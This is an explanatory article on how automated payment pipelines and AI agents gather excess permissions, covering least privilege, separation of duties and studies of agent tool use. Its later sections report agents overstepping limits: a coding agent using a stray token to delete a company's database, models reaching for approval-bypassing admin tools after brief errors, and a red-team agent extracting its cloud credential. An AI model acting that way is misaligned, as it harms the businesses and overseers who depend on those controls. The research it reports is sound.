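# Why automated pipelines concentrate the rights to read, pay and record in one identity

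## Identities, permissions and divided duties in a payment workflow

An automated payment pipeline is a program, or a chain of programs, that reads a supplier's invoice, pays it and records the payment in the company's books. The program signs in to the mailbox, the bank and the accounting system with a user account, and each system checks what that account is allowed to do. If a company runs the whole chain under one user account, that account can read the documents, send the money and write the record of what it sent. Companies that pay by hand usually divide those jobs among several people, for reasons that long predate computers.

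### The invoice pipeline

For example, in a mid-sized company that has not yet automated anything, a clerk reads the invoices that suppliers email in, looks up each supplier in the company's list, checks for a matching order, and creates a payment in the banking system. No money moves until a manager releases the payment. A bookkeeper then posts it to the ledger, the company's own record of money in and out. Finally, a controller, who is responsible for the books, compares the ledger with the bank's statement, which accountants call reconciliation, and signs off when the two agree.

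The company then writes a program to do all of it and gives the program one account to use everywhere. The work still has six steps, and each step needs particular permissions.

| Step | Who did it by hand | Permissions the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Clerk | mailbox read |
| 2. Check supplier and order | Clerk | supplier read, order read |
| 3. Create the payment | Clerk | supplier read, payment create |
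| 4. Release the payment | Manager | payment release |
| 5. Post it to the ledger | Bookkeeper | ledger post |
| 6. Reconcile ledger and bank statement | Controller | bank statement read, ledger read, reconciliation sign-off |

The table contains nine different permissions, not ten, because "supplier read" appears twice. Step 3 needs it for the supplier's bank details. Five are read rights, which give the program access to its inputs: mailbox, supplier, order, bank statement and ledger. Payment create and payment release are payment rights. Ledger post and reconciliation sign-off are record rights, since they are used to write or confirm the account of what happened.

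In the manual version, nobody held both a payment right and a record right, and nobody could both create and release a payment. The program's account holds all nine permissions all the time. Over six steps, that makes 54 pairings of a step with a permission, and the work uses ten of them. The other 44 are excess permissions, which the account holds at a step that does not need them, such as the right to release a payment while the program is opening an email.

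### Identity, permission and authority

An identity is the account under which a person or program acts, and to which computer systems attribute those actions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it a principal and describes it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". When a pipeline running under one identity replaces four people, the logs show one name instead of four, and they attribute both releasing a payment and posting it to the same identity.

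A service identity, which engineers often call a service account, belongs to a program rather than a person. The program proves its identity with a credential, which is a key, a token or a password. The bank's computer treats anyone who uses a copy of that credential as the program.

A permission is a rule that lets an identity perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as "may create payments". Authority is broader and covers everything the identity can bring about, directly or by causing other programs to act. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro argued that analysis of access control should focus on authority, and that most of it had looked only at permissions.

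An identity can sometimes send money without having permission to release payments. Suppose the company gives step 3 its own identity, with only the supplier read and payment create permissions. Suppose also that the banking system automatically releases any payment under €500, because somebody turned that setting on years ago to save the manager time. The step 3 identity can then send €499 to any account, repeatedly. Its list of permissions wouldn't show this, because the setting is in a different program.

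It gets worse, because authority can change while the permissions stay exactly as they were. Alan Karp made this point in reply to Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread about whether the two words are worth keeping apart: if the program that an identity calls starts to behave differently, the identity's authority changes too. So if the treasurer raises the automatic limit from €500 to €5,000, the step 3 identity can send ten times as much per payment, and a review of its permissions before and after would find no difference. (The terms do confuse people. Nicol finds them nearly synonymous in ordinary English, and another member of the list would rather say "ability" than "authority".)

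Working out an identity's authority is therefore harder than listing its permissions, but Miller and Shapiro's method helps. It treats permissions as arrows in a diagram. If no chain of arrows leads from the identity to the bank account, the identity has no authority over the account, at least through the system's official channels. If a chain does exist, the identity may have authority, and somebody has to check how the programs along the chain behave.

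### Least privilege and the second key

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protecting information in computers. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They add that it helps auditors, who have fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege.

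Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock, which makes it more robust than a lock that needs only one. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits Roger Needham with pointing out that this applies to computers. Once the lock is shut, the owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs, and from then on "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. In the manual company, the two keys were the right to create a payment and the right to release it. In business processes, the principle is usually called separation of duties, and it means that no single identity should be able to complete a sensitive transaction alone.

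Saltzer and Schroeder thought of all eight principles, including these two, as warnings rather than laws. A violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

"Least privilege" is also ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro point out that it could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The step 3 identity from the example above satisfies the permission reading with its two permissions, but it fails the authority reading because it can send €499, which was not planned.

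### Why accountants keep the jobs apart

Accountants break a payment into separate functions. Authorisation is the decision to make it, custody is holding the asset, recording is writing the transaction down, and reconciliation is checking that record against one written by someone else. The list varies slightly between rulebooks. The Arizona General Accounting Office (2022) includes authorisation, recording and custody among the duties that should go to different work units, or at least to different people within a unit. The US Government Accountability Office, which sets the internal-control rules for federal agencies, adds review, and its *Federal Internal Control Standards* state that no one person should control all the key aspects of a transaction.

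A thief has to get the money out and keep anyone from noticing; GAO likewise describes the motive of fraud as both to commit and to conceal. Divided duties assign the access needed for each task to different people. Suppose the manager talks the clerk into setting up a payment to his brother-in-law's firm, then releases it. The bookkeeper sees a payment with no order behind it and asks about it. If the manager could also post to the ledger, he would enter the payment as "office repairs", the ledger would match the bank statement, and the controller's comparison would find no discrepancy. Reconciliation needs its own person for a similar reason, because a bookkeeper who reconciles his own ledger can find a difference and not report it.

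In a company that pays by bank transfer, nobody handles cash, so custody is in effect the permission to release a payment. The manager in the example therefore has both authorisation and custody, two duties that, on a strict reading, should belong to different people. The company compensates by not letting him create the payments he releases.

Dividing duties also helps catch honest mistakes. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules* (2026), recommends that one person prepare a report and a second person review and file it, because the second should catch the first one's errors. The office's guide for local governments gives a clearer example of undivided duties, in which one employee takes in the cash, writes the deposit slip, takes the deposit to the bank and balances the statement at the end of the month. The office says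 it has plenty of such examples in its files.

Good software does not by itself ensure that duties are divided. In Graduate School USA's *Strengthening Compliance*, an auditor describes a financial system that technically met every regulatory requirement while one staff member controlled purchasing, invoice approval and payment. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed organisation, but the same pattern is worth looking for in a pipeline, where rights can be badly divided across systems even when each system is in order.

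GAO concedes that separating duties cannot fully prevent fraud, because two employees can collude. Separation also requires more staff, and GAO tells managers who have too few people to design another control. The Washington auditors suggest that someone knowledgeable periodically review a sample of the finished work. This review can find a problem afterward, but that is less useful when the money has already been paid out.

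GAO applies the same rule to information technology. Nobody should control all the critical stages of a process or be able to override an automated one, and an agency may need to have different people design, test and install a system. The rule still applies when no human touches the payment, even though GAO refers to "individuals" throughout and a service identity isn't one, because anyone who can change the payment program's code or copy its credential controls all six steps.

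### Clark and Wilson's version for computers

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared military and commercial security policy. Military policy was mostly about secrecy, or who may read what. They argued that businesses worry more about integrity, meaning whether the records are right and whether anybody can falsify them to steal. By October of that year a workshop had met in response, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* documents.

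The Clark-Wilson model takes two practices from bookkeeping. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that users may change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping makes every change in one account show up in another. The second is separation of duty. The computer keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a program and the data that user may run it on, and blocks anything not on the list. A person has to certify that the list keeps incompatible duties apart, because the computer cannot determine which combinations are dangerous. Whoever certifies a program may not also run it.

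For the manual company, the list might contain (manager, release program, waiting payments) and (bookkeeper, posting program, ledger). If the whole process is automated under one service identity, the programs and data can stay the same, but every triple now begins with the same name. The computer still enforces the list correctly, but the list no longer divides the duties, because that depended on having different names in the first column.

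Critics objected that Clark and Wilson's model was too strict and that it relied too heavily on approved programs being correct. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a commercial product widely used for financial transactions that enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duty, but failed the model's rules. A system can therefore divide duties properly without following the model, and formal rules for doing so have multiplied since. The second objection arises because business software changes constantly, and each change could make an approved program do something that nobody certified.

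### Passing one test and failing the other

Whether the invoice pipeline's service identity violates least privilege depends on how its job is defined. Eight of its nine permissions are excess if the job is to open an email, but it needs all nine to process supplier invoices from arrival to reconciliation, and the program stops working if anyone removes one. An auditor who uses the broader definition will therefore find no excess permissions.

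The same identity can create a payment, release it, post it and sign off the reconciliation without anyone else's agreement, so the workflow has almost no separation of duties.

Limiting how long the identity holds each permission does not solve this problem either. If the company grants each permission only when its step begins and withdraws it when the step ends, the identity never holds more than three permissions at once, and none that the current step does not need. But the same identity still performs every step, so whoever controls the program at the start of the run will have had use of all nine permissions by the end, without needing a second party's approval.

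A workflow can also separate duties while violating least privilege. If one identity can create payments, another can release them, and both can read payroll files that neither needs, then no single identity can pay alone, but both hold excess permissions. Neither principle implies the other, because least privilege limits how much harm one misused identity can do, while separation of duties sets how many identities must be misused to make an improper payment.

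AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call to reach a goal. Recent work on them shows how easily a design can adopt the first principle without the second. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) draw on Saltzer and Schroeder and consider a personal agent that may send its user's emails and make payments. Their framework, AgentSandbox, creates a short-lived agent for each task and gives it only the data that the task requires. They tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in a document or web page as an instruction. On the banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 49.31% of the time with no defence and 5.56% with AgentSandbox.

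That is a large improvement. The design behind it names four principles: defence in depth, least privilege, complete mediation (checking every access, every time) and psychological acceptability. It does not name separation of privilege. The framework can have the agent ask the user for a justification before disclosing more information than the policy allows, which is something like a second key for data. A second key for payments would require another identity to agree before the money left, including in the one banking attack in eighteen that still succeeded.

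## How a pipeline's permissions gather in one service identity

The company in the example ended up with one service identity holding nine permissions, which could easily have happened without anybody planning it. An engineer automates invoice reading, then payments, then bookkeeping, and each time she adds the permissions the new step needs to the program's existing account. Each addition is reasonable, but the permissions accumulate because she rarely has occasion to remove one.

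### The union of what the steps need

If every step runs under the same identity, that identity must hold every permission that any step needs. If step *i* needs the set of permissions $N_i$, then for the pipeline to work, the identity's set $G$ must contain the union of all the $N_i$. The excess at step *i* is $G \setminus N_i$, the permissions the identity holds that the step doesn't need.

In the invoice pipeline, the union is all nine permissions, and the excess varies from step to step.

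| Step | Permissions it needs | Excess if the identity holds 9 | Excess if it holds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2. Check supplier and order | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3. Create the payment | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 4. Release the payment | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 5. Post it to the ledger | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 6. Reconcile | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 44 of 54 (81%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The last column adds a tenth permission, "supplier edit", which no step needs. The column before it shows the best result possible with a shared identity, because $G$ is exactly the union in that column and removing any permission would break a step. To get below 81%, the company would have to split the identity or restrict which permissions it can use at each step.

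The excess also grows faster than the pipeline does. Suppose the company adds a seventh step, which emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way and needs an "email send" permission. The six old steps each gain a permission they don't need, and the new step starts out with nine of them. One useful permission has therefore added 15 excess pairings, and the total is now 59 of 70, or 84%. In a pipeline of *n* steps that each need one permission, all different, the excess share is $1 - 1/n$, so it is 50% for two steps and 90% for ten. (With an AI agent, the union is harder even to write down beforehand, because the model chooses which tools to call.)

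These percentages count every permission equally, though some matter more than others. Adding "supplier edit" raises the total only from 81% to 83%, but a program that can change a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier can send money to any account.

Researchers have measured this kind of excess in GitHub Actions, a service that programmers use to build, test and publish software automatically. A pipeline there consists of jobs, which are divided into steps, many of which run components that strangers wrote. All the steps in a job share one temporary credential. Developers can set its permissions for the whole job but not for individual steps.

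Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2026), in *Granite*, examined 12,915 jobs from 500 pipelines in the most popular repositories. They used a published database to look up the permissions each component needs, combined them for each job, and checked whether any step would hold a permission that only another step needed. That was true of 5,986 jobs, or 46.3%. But a job with one step can't have this problem, and the database had no entry for many components. Among the 6,175 jobs that had at least two steps with known needs, the share was 97%. The test also assumes that developers grant each job exactly the combined permissions, so it ignores any extra ones.

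In one of the paper's examples, a job fetches the code, lists the files that a proposed change would alter, and posts comments on the change. The listing step only needs to read proposed changes, but it can also approve them because it shares a credential with the commenting step, which needs write access. In March 2025 an attacker took over the same listing component and made it print credentials into the logs of the pipelines that used it, which affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

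It is less clear how much of the excess matters. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of the jobs they had flagged, recorded which permissions each step used, and confirmed excess in 38. The number fell to 14 when they left out three read permissions that anyone has on a public repository, though those permissions would matter more on a private one. In a separate group of 42 jobs with excess permissions, an average of six steps held write access and one needed it, which is the $1 - 1/n$ pattern with $n = 6$.

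### Roles that come ready-made

An engineer setting up an account usually assigns one of the provider's ready-made roles that sounds right, such as "accounts payable", rather than picking nine permissions from a list of several hundred. The role's designer had in mind a typical accounts department, where somebody has to correct suppliers' details, so the role includes "supplier edit".

Removing the tenth permission means writing a custom role and maintaining it as the software changes, which is much more work than keeping the ready-made one. The provider can also add permissions to a ready-made role without the customer doing anything. In December 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, accidentally gave a support role permission to read stored files, though it had intended the role only for viewing metadata.

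Developers who write their own permission rules often use a wildcard, a single line that grants every operation a service offers. Amazon's file storage offers more than a hundred operations, and most programs use only a few. Wildcards can also apply to resources, so that a program that needs to post to one ledger can post to any of them.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, looked for excess permissions in 789 applications written for AWS Lambda, which runs small programs called functions on demand. Their tool, PrivLess, searches an application's source code for calls to Amazon's services, works out from the documentation which permissions those calls need, and compares them with the permissions the developers granted. It found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%.

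One of the applications, which manages a to-do list, has five functions that each need one permission, but a single policy gives all five the same six permissions. Of the resulting 30 function-permission pairings, 25 (83%) are excess. Five functions that each need one permission can use at most five different permissions, so at least one of the six is unnecessary for all of them.

The paper's headline figure is that PrivLess could in principle remove 99.65% of permissions, since developers had granted 538,390 in total and the applications needed 1,896. Most of the granted permissions came from wildcards. The 184 applications that used wildcards held 2,878 permissions on average and the other 605 held about 15, so less than a quarter of the sample accounts for about 98% of the total. The paper gives two different averages for permissions granted per application, 418.75 in the introduction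 and 683.37 in the results. The medians, nine granted and one needed, are a better guide.

PrivLess probably overstates the excess somewhat, because it can miss calls made through another company's software library or directly over the web. It then treats the permissions for those calls as unnecessary, though it adds some back if they look plausible. The sample is public GitHub code that uses one deployment tool and one cloud provider, so it isn't a sample of companies' payment systems. Twelve applications held permissions of the kind that could make records less trustworthy by switching off an audit log or deleting an alarm, and PrivLess found none that needed them.

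### Only a missing permission causes an error

Suppose the invoice program fails on its first Friday because its account can't release payments. The bank's system returns only "permission denied." Suppliers are waiting, so the engineer gives the account the payments administrator role, the run succeeds, and she closes the ticket. The role may also allow the account to change payment limits, but this extra permission won't cause an error that would alert her to it.

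Permissions accumulate even when everybody is competent, because a missing permission stops the program and gets fixed the same day, while the program still works if the account has too many. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, began from anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access when they fix a denial, and set out to study the question quantitatively. The paper on *Multiview*, a tool for diagnosing such denials, warns that people may notice the excess access only after somebody has exploited it.

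Yeboah-Duako and Datta rely on the same asymmetry in their method. They assume that developers gave their applications enough permissions to work, but make no assumption about whether the developers gave them more.

In one of their case studies, an application held 126 leftover grants for Amazon's image-recognition service, which it never called. In another, 517 of the 570 grants were for a software installation tool that the application didn't need while it was running. They counted these grants per function, much like the pairings in the invoice table, so one unnecessary line in a shared policy counts many times.

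Google Cloud warns its customers that service accounts tend to gain more access as applications gain functions, and that people may forget to revoke access that is no longer needed. It also points out that a developer deploying an application for the first time may not know which permissions the application needs. It's understandable that people grant too many, since doing so can save them an afternoon of working through one denial after another.

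### What another identity costs

Giving each step its own identity, with only the permissions that step needs, would remove the excess permissions from the invoice pipeline, but it would also replace one credential with six. Somebody would have to issue each credential, store it where only the right step can read it, and renew it before it expires. If the company renews credentials every three months, it would have 24 renewals a year instead of four, and forgetting any one would stop the supplier payments.

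One obstacle to separating permissions on GitHub is the extra programming. Developers can put each step in a separate job with its own permissions, but jobs don't share files the way steps do, so developers have to pass data between them explicitly. They could instead create a narrow credential for each step, but Moazen and colleagues point out that GitHub would still expose the job's shared credential to every step. The steps would therefore keep their excess permissions despite the extra work.

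AWS Lambda makes the division easier by letting each function have its own permissions. This is the recommended practice, but developers mostly don't follow it. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, 699 of the 789 applications (88.6%) used a single policy for all their functions, and only 52 (6.6%) relied entirely on separate ones. Applications with a single policy averaged 739 permissions, compared with 23 for those with separate policies.

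Some of that difference may come from the developers, because people who write separate policies are probably more careful in general. Separate policies also didn't eliminate the excess. According to the paper, the possible reduction was 41% for those applications and 74% for the ones with a single policy.

Once several programs share an identity, separating them gets harder. According to Google Cloud's guidance, its audit logs contain the name of the service account but not the name of the application that used it. An engineer who wants to split a shared account therefore can't always tell from the log which program needs which permission. When the company retires one of the programs, it may not know whether it can delete the account too.

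When parts of an application have different needs, Google suggests giving each part its own service account and adding a supervisor account that requests short-lived credentials for them. Each part then holds fewer permissions. But the supervisor can request a credential for any of the other accounts, so it can still use all their permissions, even though its own list of permissions is short.

### Accounts that arrive with broad permissions

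Sometimes the platform creates the identity, rather than anyone at the company. When a customer starts using Google's virtual machines, for instance, Google creates a default service account. Depending on the customer's settings, that account may automatically get the Editor role, which lets it read and modify everything in the project. If a developer starts a machine without specifying an account, the machine can use this one and get its broad permissions.

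Google describes the automatic grant as a convenience that its services can work without, and strongly recommends turning it off. Google Cloud blocks it by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024. Older organisations have to switch on the block themselves, and the block doesn't remove the role from accounts that already have it. Somebody has to find those accounts, work out what they use and replace the role, which could easily break something.

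In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI agents. Its report, *Double Agents*, describes how an agent that a customer deployed there ran by default under a Google-managed service identity with more permissions than the agent needed. The researchers built an agent designed to misbehave and used it to obtain the identity's credential, which let them read all the data in the customer project's cloud storage and some of Google's restricted software.

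This was a demonstration in a controlled environment, and Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against such attacks. The finding mostly concerned read rights. Google told the researchers that other controls prevented the identity from altering the software it uses in production. The credential's settings covered Gmail and Google Drive, but the identity lacked the further permissions needed to access them. An agent that handles invoices could still have exposed the company's contracts and bank letters if they were kept in the same storage.

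In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. This is good advice, but it only helps customers who read it. According to Google Cloud's *vertexai.genai.types.IdentityType*, a reference page last updated on 29 May 2026, an agent still runs under the default identity unless the developer specifies another.

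Google now also offers a separate identity for each agent, but developers have to select it. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* suggests that it can be easier to grant common permissions, such as writing logs, to all the agents in a project at once and to reserve sensitive ones, such as access to data, for individual agents. This seems sensible for routine permissions, but a company would need to watch what it adds to the common set, because every agent in the project gets it.

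### Permissions for a task that runs once a year

Suppose the invoice program also has a job that it does only at the annual close. Each January it reopens the previous year's ledger for an hour to post invoices that arrived late, which requires a "ledger reopen" permission. An engineer who reviews the account in June sees that the program hasn't used this permission for five months, so it looks just like one the program no longer needs.

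If she removes either permission, nothing happens at first. She gets no credit for removing a real leftover, but without "ledger reopen" the program fails in January while the auditors are waiting. By then she may have forgotten the change. She may understandably leave both permissions where they are.

Better tools only partly help with this. Granite, which Moazen and colleagues built, can record which permissions each step uses, but only during the recorded runs. PrivLess examines the code itself, so it could find the January task before it runs, but it can miss other things. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested its reduced permissions on five applications, one of which they couldn't deploy. In the other four, they found one function that really did break, because PrivLess had missed a call made through another company's software. One failure is a good result for a tool like this, but a finance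 department may not want to risk a similar failure in its own pipeline.

Removing a whole identity is riskier still. Google Cloud warns that deleting a service account used by a running program can make all or part of an application fail, and it advises disabling an unused account for a while before deleting it.

### Paying and posting together

Engineers also have a technical reason to give one identity the rights to both pay and record. If the program sends a payment and crashes before posting it, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and the program might pay it again when it restarts. If it posts the payment first and crashes before sending it, the ledger shows a payment that never happened.

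The usual protection is a database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A payment at an outside bank can't be part of the transaction, but the program can write the payment instruction and the ledger entry in one transaction, then send the instruction to the bank. A transaction normally runs over a single database connection, which the program opens under a single identity. So the simplest reliable design gives one identity the right to write both the instruction and the ledger entry.

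Splitting the two rights later would bring back the gap between paying and posting unless the team built extra machinery to keep a payment and its ledger entry consistent across two identities. A team that already has a working transaction has little reason to build it. Unlike the other causes, which come from haste or somebody else's default setting, this one comes from engineers trying to keep the books correct. The design does help with that, but it also gives one identity both the rights that the manual company had kept apart.

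### The case for one identity

There are decent arguments for leaving the pipeline as it is. Every credential can leak, and one is easier to protect than six. When something fails, the engineer has one account to check. If somebody steals the credential, the company can stop everything at once by disabling that account, whereas with six identities it would have to work out which ones the thief has or disable them all. Google recommends a dedicated service account for each application, and the invoice pipeline already meets that recommendation if the company counts it as one application.

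Splitting can also achieve less than it appears to. If the company stores all six credentials on the same server, anyone who takes over the server still gets all nine permissions. Separate permissions also don't protect data that the steps share. Moazen and colleagues acknowledge that under Granite a malicious step can still alter a file that a later step publishes with its own, legitimate permission. In the invoice pipeline, a compromised step 2 could change the account number in the file it hands to step 3, and step 3 would create the wrong payment without exceeding its permissions.

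These arguments are probably enough for a program that reads sales figures and emails a weekly summary. They are weaker for payments. A thief who steals the invoice pipeline's only credential can pay himself and then approve the accounts, so the company may not learn that it needs to revoke the credential. Even if someone becomes suspicious, they may wait until they are sure before disabling the account, because doing so stops every supplier payment. In exchange for these risks, the company in the example saves 20 credential renewals a year and some programming.

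## How AI agents come to hold and use more authority than a task needs

Suppose the company replaces its invoice program with an AI agent. The engineer connects the agent to the mailbox, the supplier list, the order system, the bank and the ledger, and gives it a single instruction to process the day's supplier invoices. On most days the agent will probably follow the same six steps as the old program. The old program would have stopped at an invoice with no order number, but the agent may search old emails for one, look for an order of about the right amount, or write to the supplier and ask.

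### Permissions for steps nobody has listed

Because the model chooses the agent's steps as it runs, the engineer has to predict which permissions those steps will need. If she grants only the nine that the usual steps use, the agent gets stuck on unusual invoices, which are the ones the company most wanted help with. So she adds "email send", "order edit" and "supplier edit" in case the agent needs them. On an ordinary day, the agent uses none of these three, and in 62 of the 72 pairings of a step with a permission (86%), the step now has a permission it doesn't need.

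The available permissions also tend to be broader than the task needs. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) gives the example of OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user in another. OAuth grants a whole type of operation, such as "transfer", when the task may only require sending $100 to Bob. The old invoice program had an equally broad permission, but its code always took the payee and the amount from the same places, whereas an agent fills them in itself each time. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), least privilege for an agent has to apply each time the model chooses a command, target or retry.

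An engineer who knows what the task is may still not find a single smallest set of permissions for it. Suppose the agent needs a supplier's bank details, which are in the supplier list and also in a letter the supplier emailed. Permission to read either the supplier list or the mailbox would be enough, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found no single smallest set for 3.2% of Google tasks and for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, calendars and files. The competing sets always allow different operations, so a company that follows least privilege may still have to choose whether to expose its supplier list or its mail.

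### Borrowed credentials

Often nobody chooses an agent's permissions, because the agent runs on the credentials of whoever started it. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes this practice as common. It's convenient because the employee's account already works, so nobody has to request a new one.

An agent that runs with an employee's permissions gets every permission the employee has collected over the years. A clerk may still be able to open the payroll folder because she once covered for a colleague, though she hasn't looked at it since. Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-access company Immuta, argues that an agent shouldn't get the same trust as its user, because it may find ways to finish a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical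 AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he says the first thing he wants to know about an agent is whether it has its own identity or depends on the user's permissions.

Scott also mentions agents that work for several employees with different permissions. In the manual company, the clerk could create payments and the manager could release them. If they connect their accounts to the same agent, it can create and release payments, a combination that neither employee had and nobody approved.

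Coding agents inherit even more authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) lists several popular products that run on a developer's own machine and can execute commands, change files and use the network. Users rarely spell out what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it.

As a result, an agent can find credentials nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, according to its founder, Jer Crane. The agent had hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, where programmers try out changes. It searched the code and used a token it found in an unrelated file. The token carried blanket permissions over the company's account at its hosting provider, and the deletion took nine seconds. DZone's *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, which retells the story, notes that nobody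 had attacked the company. This is a second-hand version of one party's account, but the mechanism is simple. Someone had left a powerful credential where the agent could read it, so its permission to read files also let it delete a database.

Some agents also pass authority on by dividing a task among sub-agents and deciding what each may use. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes an agent that had to review satellite images, survey data and legal documents to judge whether a reported boundary change was justified. With an ordinary model, the agent gave its legal sub-agent the whole documents folder and three tools for reading and searching it. With a model trained to grant less, it gave the sub-agent one PDF and permission to read it. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task and the ordinary one completed four, so the narrower grants did no harm here, though this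 is a single case that the paper presents as representative.

### Pilots that keep their access

A company usually tries an agent out before relying on it. During the trial, an engineer grants it broad permissions to see what it does with them, and the risk seems small because a clerk checks every payment. The trial goes well, so the company sends the agent all its invoices and the clerk moves to other work. The agent still has the permissions meant for the trial, and removing any of them would mean testing everything again.

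Pilots that fail can leave permissions behind too. A survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found that organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. Cequence adds that many of these pilots had real access to company systems and credentials that nobody cleaned up.

The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) carried out the survey, published in August 2026. It questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that are deploying or evaluating agents. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 48.5% felt very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least-privilege access. Even if everyone who set up least-privilege access was very confident, at least 15.8% of the sample were very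 confident without having set up the access limits that would justify it. That minimum rises to about 61% with Cequence's headline figure of 94%, which counts people who were confident to any degree.

In EMA's survey, 65% of organisations said that an agent had done something outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2%, or about 19% of the whole sample, said it had measurably hurt the business, for example by exposing data or losing money. EMA's report names excess access as the direct cause of the incidents, but a survey like this can't establish that. An agent can also go outside its purpose with permissions it needs, for instance by paying an invoice that the company is disputing. Cequence also benefits if readers find the numbers alarming.

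### Holding authority and using it

An excess permission in a fixed program does little harm until somebody steals the credential or changes the code. A program with permission to edit supplier records won't edit them if its code has no instruction to do so. An agent might use any permission it holds on any run, because the model picks the tools. The company decides how much authority an agent holds, but how much of it the agent uses depends largely on the model, and researchers have started to measure that use separately.

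In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, a test made of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can finish it alone. Three are standard tools, and the other three have more privilege than the task needs, for example because they skip an approval or reach everyone's records instead of one person's. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the standard tools were sufficient, since otherwise picking a more powerful one could be sensible.

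The agent has five turns. The first call to any standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool works. The high-privilege tools always work the first time. The main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried every standard tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The business tasks, which include finance, are probably the closest to the invoice pipeline. Rates on those tasks ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B.

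### What a temporary error does

GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool too early in 53 of the 544 tasks. It chose that tool first in only 5 of them. The other 48 cases came after at least one error. GPT-5.2 had already tried one standard tool in 13 of these and two in 35.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent running on Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent calls the normal enrolment tool, which returns an error saying that the service is temporarily unreachable and the call should be retried. Without retrying or trying either of the two other standard tools available, the agent calls an administrator's tool that bypasses the usual constraints and forces the enrolment through. It then tells the user that the enrolment went through by administrative override.

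This resembles the engineer's response to "permission denied", which was to grant an administrator role, except that she had a real permission problem. A brief outage is no evidence that the agent needs more authority. In the invoice pipeline, the bank connection might drop while the agent is submitting a payment for approval. If the agent also has a tool that releases payments directly, it may try that next, and the supplier will be paid either way.

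In a follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same tasks with the errors removed, so that every tool worked. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with 70.4% when the standard tools failed first. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 87.7%. They didn't run this comparison on the bigger commercial models, but the 5 cases in which GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first suggest something similar.

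### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

The follow-up mainly tested whether agents choose better when they know how much privilege each tool carries. Parkinson and colleagues ran all 544 tasks on eight models under five conditions.

One task is to change an employee's reporting manager after a reorganisation. The three standard tools do this through the company's normal personnel software. One edits the manager field, another moves the employee in the organisation chart, and the third files and processes a change form. The high-privilege tools make the same change by writing directly to the employee database, forcing it through an IT console, or using master credentials to update every directory in the company.

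In the first condition, the agent sees only the tools' descriptions. In the second, it is also instructed to use the minimum permissions and, after an error, to retry or try other tools at the same level first. In the third, it gets no such instruction, but each description ends with a label. The standard tools in this task are labeled "write" with a cost of 3 or 4 out of 10, and the high-privilege tools are labeled "administer" with a cost of 8 or 9. The fourth condition combines the instruction and the labels. The fifth replaces the labels with each tool's typical response time, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

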